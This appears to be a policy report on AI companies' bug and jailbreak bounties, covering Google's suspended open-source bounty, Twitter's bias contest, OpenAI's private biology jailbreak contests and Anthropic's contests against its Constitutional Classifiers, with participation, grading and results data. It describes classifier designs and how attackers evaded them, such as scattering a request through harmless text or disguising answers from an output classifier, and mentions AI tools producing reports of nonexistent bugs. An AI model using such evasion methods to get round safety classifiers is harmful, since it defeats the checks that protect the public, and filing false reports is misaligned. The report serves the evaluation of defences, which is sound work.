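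Google has had trouble with low-quality reports about ordinary software. On October 1, 2026, it stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It also cut its standard rewards for Chrome flaws because AI tools make it easy to write detailed reports of little value (ThaiCERT, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*).

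These floods consisted of reports about code, which staff can test. Jailbreak reports would probably be worse, because an AI system can generate and try prompts at least as easily as it can scan code, and somebody still has to judge whether the answers are harmful. However, Google plans to redesign its open-source programme and hasn't concluded that open-source software is unsuited to bounties. It expects to give an update in early 2027 and is still accepting reports about the software supply chain.

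A company can also limit the number of reports without excluding all jailbreaks, by admitting only invited researchers or paying only for jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects. Google's first live hacking event for AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, was by invitation and produced a little over 70 reports, according to Google. The volume of reports is therefore a good argument against an open offer to pay for any jailbreak, but it doesn't justify refusing to pay for the dangerous ones.

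### The people with no paid channel

OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties concentrate on dangerous knowledge, such as biology and hacking. Ordinary users are the people most likely to be hurt by a chatbot's answer, and the harm is more likely to come from bad medical advice, encouragement of self-harm or a biased assessment of a job application. Google and Microsoft don't pay researchers who report those failures, and OpenAI may pay them only under a narrow clause that it applies case by case.

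Microsoft rates the theft of a highly confidential model as critical, its top severity, but gives no severity rating to a Copilot reply that encourages suicide. Microsoft may well act faster on the reply than on the theft. But the rating determines who gets paid, and therefore what outside researchers can afford to spend months looking for.

The companies can fairly reply that other channels suit these failures better. A distressed user who gets a bad answer can report it immediately by pressing a button, without writing a proof of concept. The company receives the whole conversation and can compare it with thousands of others. Some failures, such as bad advice to someone in a crisis, call for clinicians to test the product before release, and a company can hire them directly. A bounty could also reward people for producing large amounts of the material the company wants to prevent. That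 would be indefensible for child abuse material, and Microsoft is right to keep it out of its research portal.

The reply is convincing for failures that show up in a single conversation, but much weaker for bias, which usually appears only across many. Suppose a model recommends 55% of job applicants with one group of names and 50% of equally qualified applicants with another. No single answer looks wrong, so nobody has a reason to report one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,600 answers for each group. A thumbs-down on one answer can't convey that result. Microsoft's portal lets researchers submit a written report, but they aren't paid for the work.

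### When companies paid for bias

In 2021, Twitter tried paying for this kind of research on an algorithm that cropped large photographs for display by predicting which part people would look at first. Users had complained that the algorithm favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own tests found a modest gap of that kind, and in May the company stopped relying on the algorithm in its phone apps. It then released the code and, on July 30, opened a week-long contest on HackerOne for people to show what other harms the algorithm could cause.

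The judges used a published rubric that gave each entry points for the type of harm it demonstrated, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out. They then adjusted the score for the damage done, the number of people affected, the likelihood of the harm and the quality of the evidence. The rubric resembled the severity ratings in a security bounty, but it also covered unintended harm.

Bogdan Kulynych, then a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated realistic faces with an image generator, then altered each one step by step to find changes that made the algorithm rate it as more eye-catching. The changes that worked tended to make faces slimmer and younger, with lighter, smoother skin and more stereotypically feminine features. This method supported a general finding about the algorithm, whereas differences between a few photographs of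 real people could have been attributed to lighting or background. Other entrants showed that the algorithm could crop out people with white or grey hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic.

The contest avoided several of the difficulties with content bounties. Twitter had a single algorithm to test, and entrants could run it themselves as often as they liked. The same picture gave the same crop each time, so judges could easily repeat a result. The deadline limited the number of entries. A chatbot lacks these advantages because outsiders usually can't run a commercial model on their own computers, its answers vary, and the company may replace the model before the judges have finished. Twitter's response to the bias also supports the point about discrete fixes. The company largely gave up on automatic cropping in the places where most people would see it, rather than repairing the algorithm.

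Twitter never ran a second contest. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and within days it laid off most of the machine-learning ethics team that had organized the first contest. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organizes public tests of AI systems.

Humane Intelligence began running bias bounties in 2024. The first drew on conversations from a large public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and entrants were asked to produce data for testing models for bias, factual errors and misdirection. In the second, run with the Nordic counter-terrorism company Revontulet, entrants were asked to build image-recognition models that detect extremist propaganda. Like Twitter's contest, these had a fixed task, a deadline and a small prize fund. But entrants mostly produced data and tools, and no AI developer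 had promised to change a product in response to their findings.

The approach has therefore continued mainly as occasional contests outside the large AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have no standing offer to pay for evidence of bias, although Microsoft will investigate it. A company could still use Twitter's approach for a narrow product. An AI tool that ranks job applicants would suit it well, because the company could freeze one version, give researchers test access and publish in advance how large a gap between groups counts as a finding.

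### Kinds of harm, company by company

The table below shows how the three companies treat six kinds of harm in their standing public programmes. "Unpaid" means the company invites reports but offers no reward. Account abuse includes evading a ban or opening accounts in bulk. Google's entry for account abuse comes from the general abuse rules, and its entry for bias is based on the assumption that bias counts as a content issue. The table leaves out Anthropic's jailbreak programmes.

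| Kind of harm | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijack | Paid if it works at least half the time and does harm | Paid if it has a real effect on a victim | Paid if it affects another user's security |
| Data leak | Paid | Paid if the data is sensitive | Paid if at least moderate in severity |
| Jailbreak | Excluded; some paid in private programmes | Unpaid, through in-product feedback | Unpaid, through the security portal |
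| Harmful advice | Excluded, unless there is a direct path to harm and a discrete fix | Unpaid, through in-product feedback | Unpaid, through the security portal |
| Bias | Excluded, with the same exception | Unpaid, through in-product feedback | Unpaid, through the security portal |
| Account abuse | Paid | Paid if it could cause significant harm | Excluded, unless it is also a security flaw |

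## OpenAI's private bounties for biology jailbreaks

OpenAI's private biology bounties pay for universal jailbreaks, which its public programme excludes. The company announced three contests for selected researchers, starting in July 2025, and a year later turned the last into an ongoing programme. OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of them.

### How a contest works

OpenAI starts with a fixed list of questions that its safeguards should stop a model from answering. It hasn't published the questions, but selected researchers presumably see them after joining, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether a prompt had worked.

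A researcher writes a single prompt and tries it in a clean chat, one with no earlier messages. The prompt therefore has to achieve the jailbreak on its own, and staff can repeat the attempt without recreating a long exchange.

The prompt has to get past several safeguards. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, the product in the first contest, to refuse dangerous biology requests, and added two safety classifiers. A fast one flagged conversations about biology, and a slower one, itself a reasoning model, checked whether a particular answer was too dangerous to show. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that a winning prompt must not trigger moderation, so a prompt that sets off a classifier fails even if it gets ten excellent answers.

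Someone then has to check the answers, because a model can appear to comply and still give information that is wrong or too vague to use. OpenAI hasn't published a marking scheme for the contests, but its testing before the release of ChatGPT agent suggests what the checking involves. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, which OpenAI scored with guidance from a subject expert. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

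In the three contests, OpenAI offered the full prize only for the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI also sends successful prompts to a rapid remediation team. It said in 2025 that the team may reproduce the jailbreak, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the automated systems and consider whether the model needs retraining. Speed matters because the contests take place after release, so a winning prompt works on a product already in use.

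In the GPT-5 contest, a prompt that got nine good answers and one refusal wouldn't have won the $25,000 prize. If the researcher had written a second prompt that got the last answer, the pair could have won $10,000, provided no other team had already done the same. In the GPT-5.5 contest, a researcher who needed two prompts could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion.

### Why one prompt, and why biology

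OpenAI assumed in its 2025 threat model that someone trying to cause serious biological harm would have to keep questioning the AI model for weeks or months. If every question needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would have to solve a hard problem repeatedly, and each failed attempt could attract attention. OpenAI scans conversations for this kind of misuse, bans accounts and may notify the police in extreme cases. A universal jailbreak removes much of the difficulty because the attacker can reuse it.

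Requiring a single prompt to work on every question also makes it harder to win by luck. A weak prompt with an independent 50% chance on each question would clear five questions about once in 32 attempts and ten about once in 1,024. A researcher who ran it 30 times would have about a 61% chance of clearing all five at least once, but only a 3% chance of clearing all ten. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was looking for a "reproducible" jailbreak, so it presumably reruns a winning prompt, and one that had won by luck would nearly always fail the second time.

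OpenAI chose biology because it was treating ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. The possible harm is large enough to justify looking for attacks that very few people could find.

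Biology jailbreaks may also be easier to grade than hacking ones. OpenAI separates help with weaponization, which it considers unlikely to have a legitimate use, from research that could be used for good or harm, such as vaccine research. A full answer to a weaponization question is a safety failure almost regardless of who asked, which isn't true of exploit code. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many of its contest questions concern weaponization, so this advantage may be smaller than it looks.

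The case for limiting the bounty to biology is weaker now than it was in 2025, and a contest for finding jailbreaks for hacking now seems at least as useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the GPT-5.6 models High for both cybersecurity and biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, though it had access to the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, which a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework.

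### What changed from round to round

| Announced | Model in scope | Questions | Full prize | Prize for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | Five, on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 | None |
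| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 at first | Number not public | $50,000 | None announced |

The first two rounds differed mainly in the model and the moderation condition. Testing of ChatGPT agent began on July 29, 2025, twelve days after its release. For GPT-5, OpenAI took applications from August 25 to September 15 and started testing the next day.

For the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five, dropped chemistry and limited the contest to the desktop version of Codex. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. OpenAI's rules don't explain the changes, but five answers take less expert time to mark than ten, and limiting the contest to one product means everyone attacks the same safeguards. That limit also excluded jailbreaks that worked only in ChatGPT, which has far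 more users than Codex.

OpenAI also dropped the separate prize for using several prompts to get all five questions answered. This was probably a mistake, because three prompts that together get all five answers would be nearly as useful to an attacker as one, and researchers now have less reason to look for them.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 contest into the ongoing OpenAI Bio Bounty Program and doubled the reward to $50,000. The increase also applied to GPT-5.5, although testing of that model had only 18 days left. Applicants to the GPT-5.5 round didn't have to reapply. An ongoing program should miss fewer models than the occasional contests, which skipped several between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

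OpenAI's July notice leaves some rules unclear. It refers to a "predefined biosafety challenge" but doesn't give the number of questions. It also offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak", whereas the earlier rules specified the first one, so a second researcher with a different jailbreak may or may not earn the full amount.

### Which model is in scope now

GPT-5.6 is the newest model that OpenAI has publicly named as in scope. In late October 2026, OpenAI's notice still listed GPT-5.6 and no later model, although GPT-6 Astra had come out on September 3. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

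The newer models may well be in scope anyway. OpenAI said the programme would cover its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", and that it would tell the accepted researchers about changes. They therefore probably know which model to attack, but the public doesn't.

Even "GPT-5.6" is ambiguous, because it is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI protects Sol and Terra with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. Luna doesn't have these classifiers, so a universal jailbreak of Sol would show more about OpenAI's strongest safeguards than a jailbreak of Luna, but the notice doesn't distinguish between them.

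### What the missing results conceal

In its bounty announcements, OpenAI doesn't name any winners or report how many people took part, how many questions the best prompt cleared or what staff fixed as a result. When it made the programme permanent, it didn't mention how the earlier contests had turned out. The GPT-5.5 system card, quoted by the AI commentator thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, described the bounty with a sentence OpenAI had used in the ChatGPT agent card nine months earlier.

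Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the safeguards held, even from the larger prize. OpenAI might have raised the prize because nobody had won and it wanted to attract better researchers, or because somebody had won and it found the result valuable.

An announcement that nobody had won would mean little without the number of participants. If each researcher had a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, ten researchers working independently would all fail about 5% of the time, so ten failures can't rule out fairly weak safeguards. A hundred failures would be much stronger evidence, because even if each researcher had only a 3% chance, all hundred would fail only about 5% of the time.

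The hours participants spend also matter, because OpenAI accepts that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. A contest should therefore measure how long skilled people need to find one. OpenAI learns almost nothing from an unclaimed prize if participants gave up after an afternoon, but it is good news if they spent 5,000 hours trying.

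OpenAI does publish a measure like this for its own automated tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported how often the model resisted every attack as the attacker made more attempts. Those tests covered the model without the classifiers that protect it in actual use, so they can't replace results from the bounty.

The lack of results matters more because OpenAI relies on the bounty in its case for releasing products. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after ChatGPT agent's release. It considered the risk acceptable partly because it expected the bounty and the remediation team to help it find and fix them, but outsiders can't check that expectation without results.

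Publishing the prompts and answers could clearly help an attacker, and participants sign a confidentiality agreement that covers both. The number of participants or successful prompts would seem much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic has published such figures for contests against its own classifiers.

OpenAI has also been more open about other outside tests. Before it released ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions. OpenAI says it patched all seven. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, but still thought it was more resistant to biology jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

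SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that testers can describe a biology flaw and its repair without publishing an attack. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that an early variant of the model, tested with the classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI could publish a similar account of its bounty.

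### What five or ten questions measure

A prompt that works on all five questions has defeated the safeguards on those questions, but how well it would work on other dangerous questions is less certain. If the five were a random sample, a prompt that worked on only 55% of all such questions would still pass the test about 5% of the time. With ten questions, a prompt would need to work on about 74% to have the same chance of passing. By this measure, OpenAI weakened the test when it cut the list from ten questions to five.

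The questions are probably not a random sample, however. In 2025, OpenAI called the challenge a "ladder" with ten levels, which suggests that the questions get harder or follow the stages of a process. If they get harder, a prompt that works on the last one would probably work on many easier questions that aren't on the list. Five well-chosen questions could then be more informative than ten ordinary ones, but outsiders can't check how well OpenAI chose its questions.

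For GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated success on a handful of examples as only a first check. When private red-teaming companies reported a jailbreak that worked on several examples, staff then tried it on longer hacking tests, in which the model has to complete whole tasks. Longer tests can reveal whether a jailbreak damages the model's abilities, and they measure an attack's success more precisely than five written answers can. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes.

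A short list of questions also makes it easier to avoid moderation. If a classifier has an independent 10% chance of flagging each question despite the jailbreak, a set of five questions would go unflagged about 59% of the time, a set of ten about 35%, and a set of 50 about 0.5%. Such a jailbreak could win the contest but work poorly for the weeks of questioning in OpenAI's threat model.

A pass also doesn't show that the answers would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI tested this more directly in 2025 by giving people without a biology background two quizzes about creating dangerous biological agents. On one quiz, those using ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for those without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9%, compared with 37.8%. But OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, and participants used the product with its safeguards on, so the results don't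 show how much a successful jailbreak would have helped them.

A failed attempt can still reveal a dangerous flaw. OpenAI's threat model identifies critical steps, meaning those where failure would stop an attacker or slow them down significantly. A prompt that clears four questions out of five might miss a minor detail or a step the attacker can't do without, and the number of answers is the same either way. The contest also can't detect harm that builds up over many separate conversations, which OpenAI considers a different risk and judged low in 2025.

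Discretionary awards let OpenAI take these differences into account by paying well for two answers about critical steps and little for four that a textbook already covers. But researchers don't know what a partial success is worth. Someone with four answers out of five might withhold the prompt while trying for the $50,000, leaving a working jailbreak unreported on a live product. OpenAI could make this less likely by giving accepted researchers a scale of partial awards and letting them report a partial success immediately without losing their claim to the full prize.

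## Anthropic's contests against its safety classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results from its jailbreak contests, including the successful attacks. The 2024 and 2025 contests tested Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first contest, but participants found at least one in each of the next three systems. Anthropic has since replaced those systems, and the models they guarded are several generations old, so the early results are mainly of historical interest.

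### How the classifiers work

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful sample requests and answers. Anthropic varies these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the result. Anthropic also trains them on harmless requests from a contractor, so that they learn not to block too much.

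In the original design, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as the model wrote it. The output classifier kept estimating whether the full answer would be harmful and could stop it partway through. Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding rules and generating new examples, without first collecting real attacks.

Anthropic wanted outsiders to attack the classifiers before deployment because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks. The policy requires stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain or make such weapons. Anthropic must also show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get such help consistently. In August 2024 it was still preparing these safeguards for future models, so it could look for weaknesses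 before relying on the safeguards.

### The prototype test

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a contest that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic described the system to participants, gave them ten questions and asked for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody found one in two months.

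Anthropic usually puts participants' effort at more than 3,000 hours, which is near the bottom of its estimated range. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It based these figures on usage logs and participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

Participants got some harmful information. They filed 113 reports, and Anthropic analysed 85 of them. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Anthropic required the same detail as an unguarded model, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all of their reports. Results depended heavily on the question. At the half-detail level, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

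Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a partial one would still reveal worrying gaps. His criticism is fair to the headline result but less fair to the contest itself, since Anthropic scaled rewards to the number of questions answered and paid $95,000 in total.

The prototype's bigger weakness was that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a practical version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. Against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, the new version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. At the start of February 2025, however, the contest participants had attacked only the prototype, which had withstood them.

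One report in the prototype test at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a software fault. Participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this as bypassing the classifiers, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers alone. But an attacker would get the text either way, and Anthropic said a few months later that it regards jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

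### The open demo

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its safety classifiers. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize until February 5, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to clear every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

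Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count includes only people who got past the first question.

The system held for five days, and then four entrants cleared every level on the sixth and seventh. In a February 9 post reproduced by The Decoder (2025), Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced that someone had cleared all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By February 13, Anthropic had ruled that one entrant, the winning team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found one.

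The five days may reflect the length of the task more than the strength of the defence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each successful entrant needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Someone who started on the first morning and worked seven hours a day would have reached 33 hours on the fifth day. The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours, so most probably stopped long before they could have won.

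### How the grader judged answers

An automatic grader decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic first collected answers to each question from a model without safeguards and listed the details that kept appearing, such as a particular temperature. Claude then checked how many of those details a participant's answer contained. In the prototype test, an answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without safeguards, and participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. In the demo, they could use the grader repeatedly.

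The demo's pass marks were uneven relative to the unguarded model's average scores. The second and sixth questions both required 4 points, which was 91% of the model's average of 4.4 on the second question but only about 42% of its average of 9.6 on the sixth.

On seven of the eight questions, passing answers averaged between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's score. On the eighth, they scored slightly higher than the model. Anthropic takes the lower scores as a sign that jailbreaks make the model less useful, but acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they passed, which probably explains much of the gap.

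The grader sometimes refused to grade submissions, presumably because the material looked dangerous. This happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most participants tried again after a refusal, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had reached the last level without clearing it. These errors probably didn't change who won.

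More seriously, the grader could pass answers of little use. In the prototype test, the highest-scoring reports mostly worked by rewording a question until it sounded innocent, or by getting answers so long that they happened to include many of the listed details. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and found that many lacked the context someone would need to act on them. When they ran a sample of the contest's prompts on an unguarded model, only about 16% produced a passing answer, probably because participants had changed what the questions meant.

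The 0.26% figure doesn't measure this problem, because it compares the grader with a corrected version of itself. Lenient grading made the classifiers look weaker than they were, but it also gave participants an easy way to earn money. Those who were learning to score well with the grader had less reason to look for stronger attacks. Sharma and colleagues accept that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

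### How the demo differed from a real attack

Anthropic says the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use the grader to check whether an answer was good, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, which is much slower and harder. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update them when it found a weakness.

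Some evidence suggests that such updates work. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the prototype test, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although putting it into production could take days. The update also raised the share of harmless questions the classifier blocked in a biology test from 17.9% to 21.5%.

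Both differences are real, but the demo was harder than a real attack in other ways. It lasted a week, while an attacker in Anthropic's threat model has weeks or months. Participants had to get answers to every question on Anthropic's list, while a real attacker might need answers only to easier ones. Anthropic also planned to use smaller classifiers in production that would block fewer harmless requests, and it warned that they might be less robust. It is therefore hard to tell whether the finished product would be better or worse protected than the demo suggested.

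### What counted as universal

All four successful entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic ruled that only Ismailov and Asanova had used a universal jailbreak. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's borderline because he had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change his prompt for some of the others. It ruled that Valen Tagliabue's and Andres Aldana's methods weren't universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes these two entries as using several individual jailbreaks.

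The ruling decided who won the $20,000 prize, although Anthropic chose to reward all four entrants and paid $55,000 in total. It also determines whether one, two or four entrants count as having beaten the classifiers with a universal jailbreak.

The borderline ruling is easy to defend, because a person who needs the model's help to make a weapon can't supply parts of the answer. The case against counting separate jailbreaks is weaker. Like OpenAI's single-prompt rule, it assumes that an attacker with dozens of questions needs a reusable jailbreak, but the attacker may have time to rebuild one for each question. Even after clearing seven levels, the successful entrants needed at least three hours for the eighth. At three hours a question, 30 more questions would take 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. The lack of a grader might be a bigger obstacle for a real attacker than the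 extra hours.

Anthropic accepts that universality is a matter of degree, and its definitions have varied. In August 2024, it called a jailbreak universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number" of harmful questions. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject, but the prototype test required answers to all ten questions. A jailbreak that got nine answers could therefore meet the definition and still fail the test. The label still mattered in June, when Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had described the jailbreak at the centre of its dispute with the US government over Fable 5 as potentially narrow and non-universal.

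### The 2025 programme

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only round against an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards up to $25,000. The round ended on May 18. On May 22, Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing programme on Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal biology jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites.

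With that change, the bounty became part of defending a product in use. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks of its protected models to be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. It relied on the bounty, and on hired firms that watch forums and black markets, to learn when one appeared. Its ordinary security bounty still excludes jailbreaks, and under that programme's May 2026 rules they go to a separate email address for model safety.

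Anthropic also tested how useful a working jailbreak was. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may impair the model less, and groups of eight are too small to detect a modest benefit.

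*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results of attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper counts a finding as high-risk if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants made 13 such findings against the original pair of classifiers on that model, presumably many or all of them in the May round. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours' work, according to the participants.

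These four universal jailbreaks suggest that the original design was considerably weaker than the first contest indicated. They are easy to miss because Anthropic's public summary of the new work mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers, apparently the one from the demo.

### What the findings changed

Further attacks on the original classifiers revealed two general weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the classifier that checked only the output. Both methods relied on the two classifiers working separately.

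These attacks give the attacker less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on a test of graduate-level science when the questions were not disguised. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other versions that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request that produced it. This worked better than the original pair but took 50% more computation to run. Anthropic then added a less computationally demanding classifier to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. In the final design, the first screening is done by a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers a model already computes internally as it writes,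 so it needs almost no extra computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

The table shows how each design performed against bounty participants. Costs are relative to the original pair, and refusals are a share of ordinary production traffic.

| Design | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks | Cost | Refusals |
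|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computing overhead, which Anthropic estimates would be only about 1% for Claude Opus 4. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the early 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the original pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

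The new designs are probably harder to jailbreak than the original pair. The new designs together had 8 high-risk findings in 993,000 queries, while the original pair had 13 in 695,000. If all the designs were equally strong and each query were independent, a gap at least that large in favour of the new ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. There were too few findings to rank the new designs against each other. If the final system were no better than the two-stage one, it would still have had one finding or none nearly half the time.

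Participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. They found none for the two-stage system during the bounty either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier system the institute had tested could still be jailbroken, although getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

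Anthropic changed the contest rules as well as the classifiers. For the last two designs, it raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, along with the marking criteria. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, which should partly correct the earlier tendency of participants to stop as soon as they passed. However, Anthropic cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, so participants now have less reason to report the partial failures that worried Willison.

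Anthropic also had to deal with people who joined for reasons other than red-teaming. When it counted queries, it excluded participants whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because they might have been using the free access for something else. It had been giving participants credits that they could spend on other uses of Claude, and it later replaced these with access to a designated model.

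Human contests may become less central to finding weaknesses in safety classifiers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated system had beaten human participants in nearly all of a set of safety tests and found weaknesses in the company's classifiers within 48 hours.

Testing classifiers, whether with people or automated attackers, does not protect a system on which they are switched off. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from the contests that faults in the surrounding software can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak, and that companies need to test the whole system. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers off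 for those chats over 11 months. A contest would not have revealed this, because participants attack a system on which the classifiers are running.

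## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic's early contests mainly tested whether a jailbreak was universal. In June 2026, a much narrower jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The scale would probably have narrowed the June dispute to a single question but not settled it.

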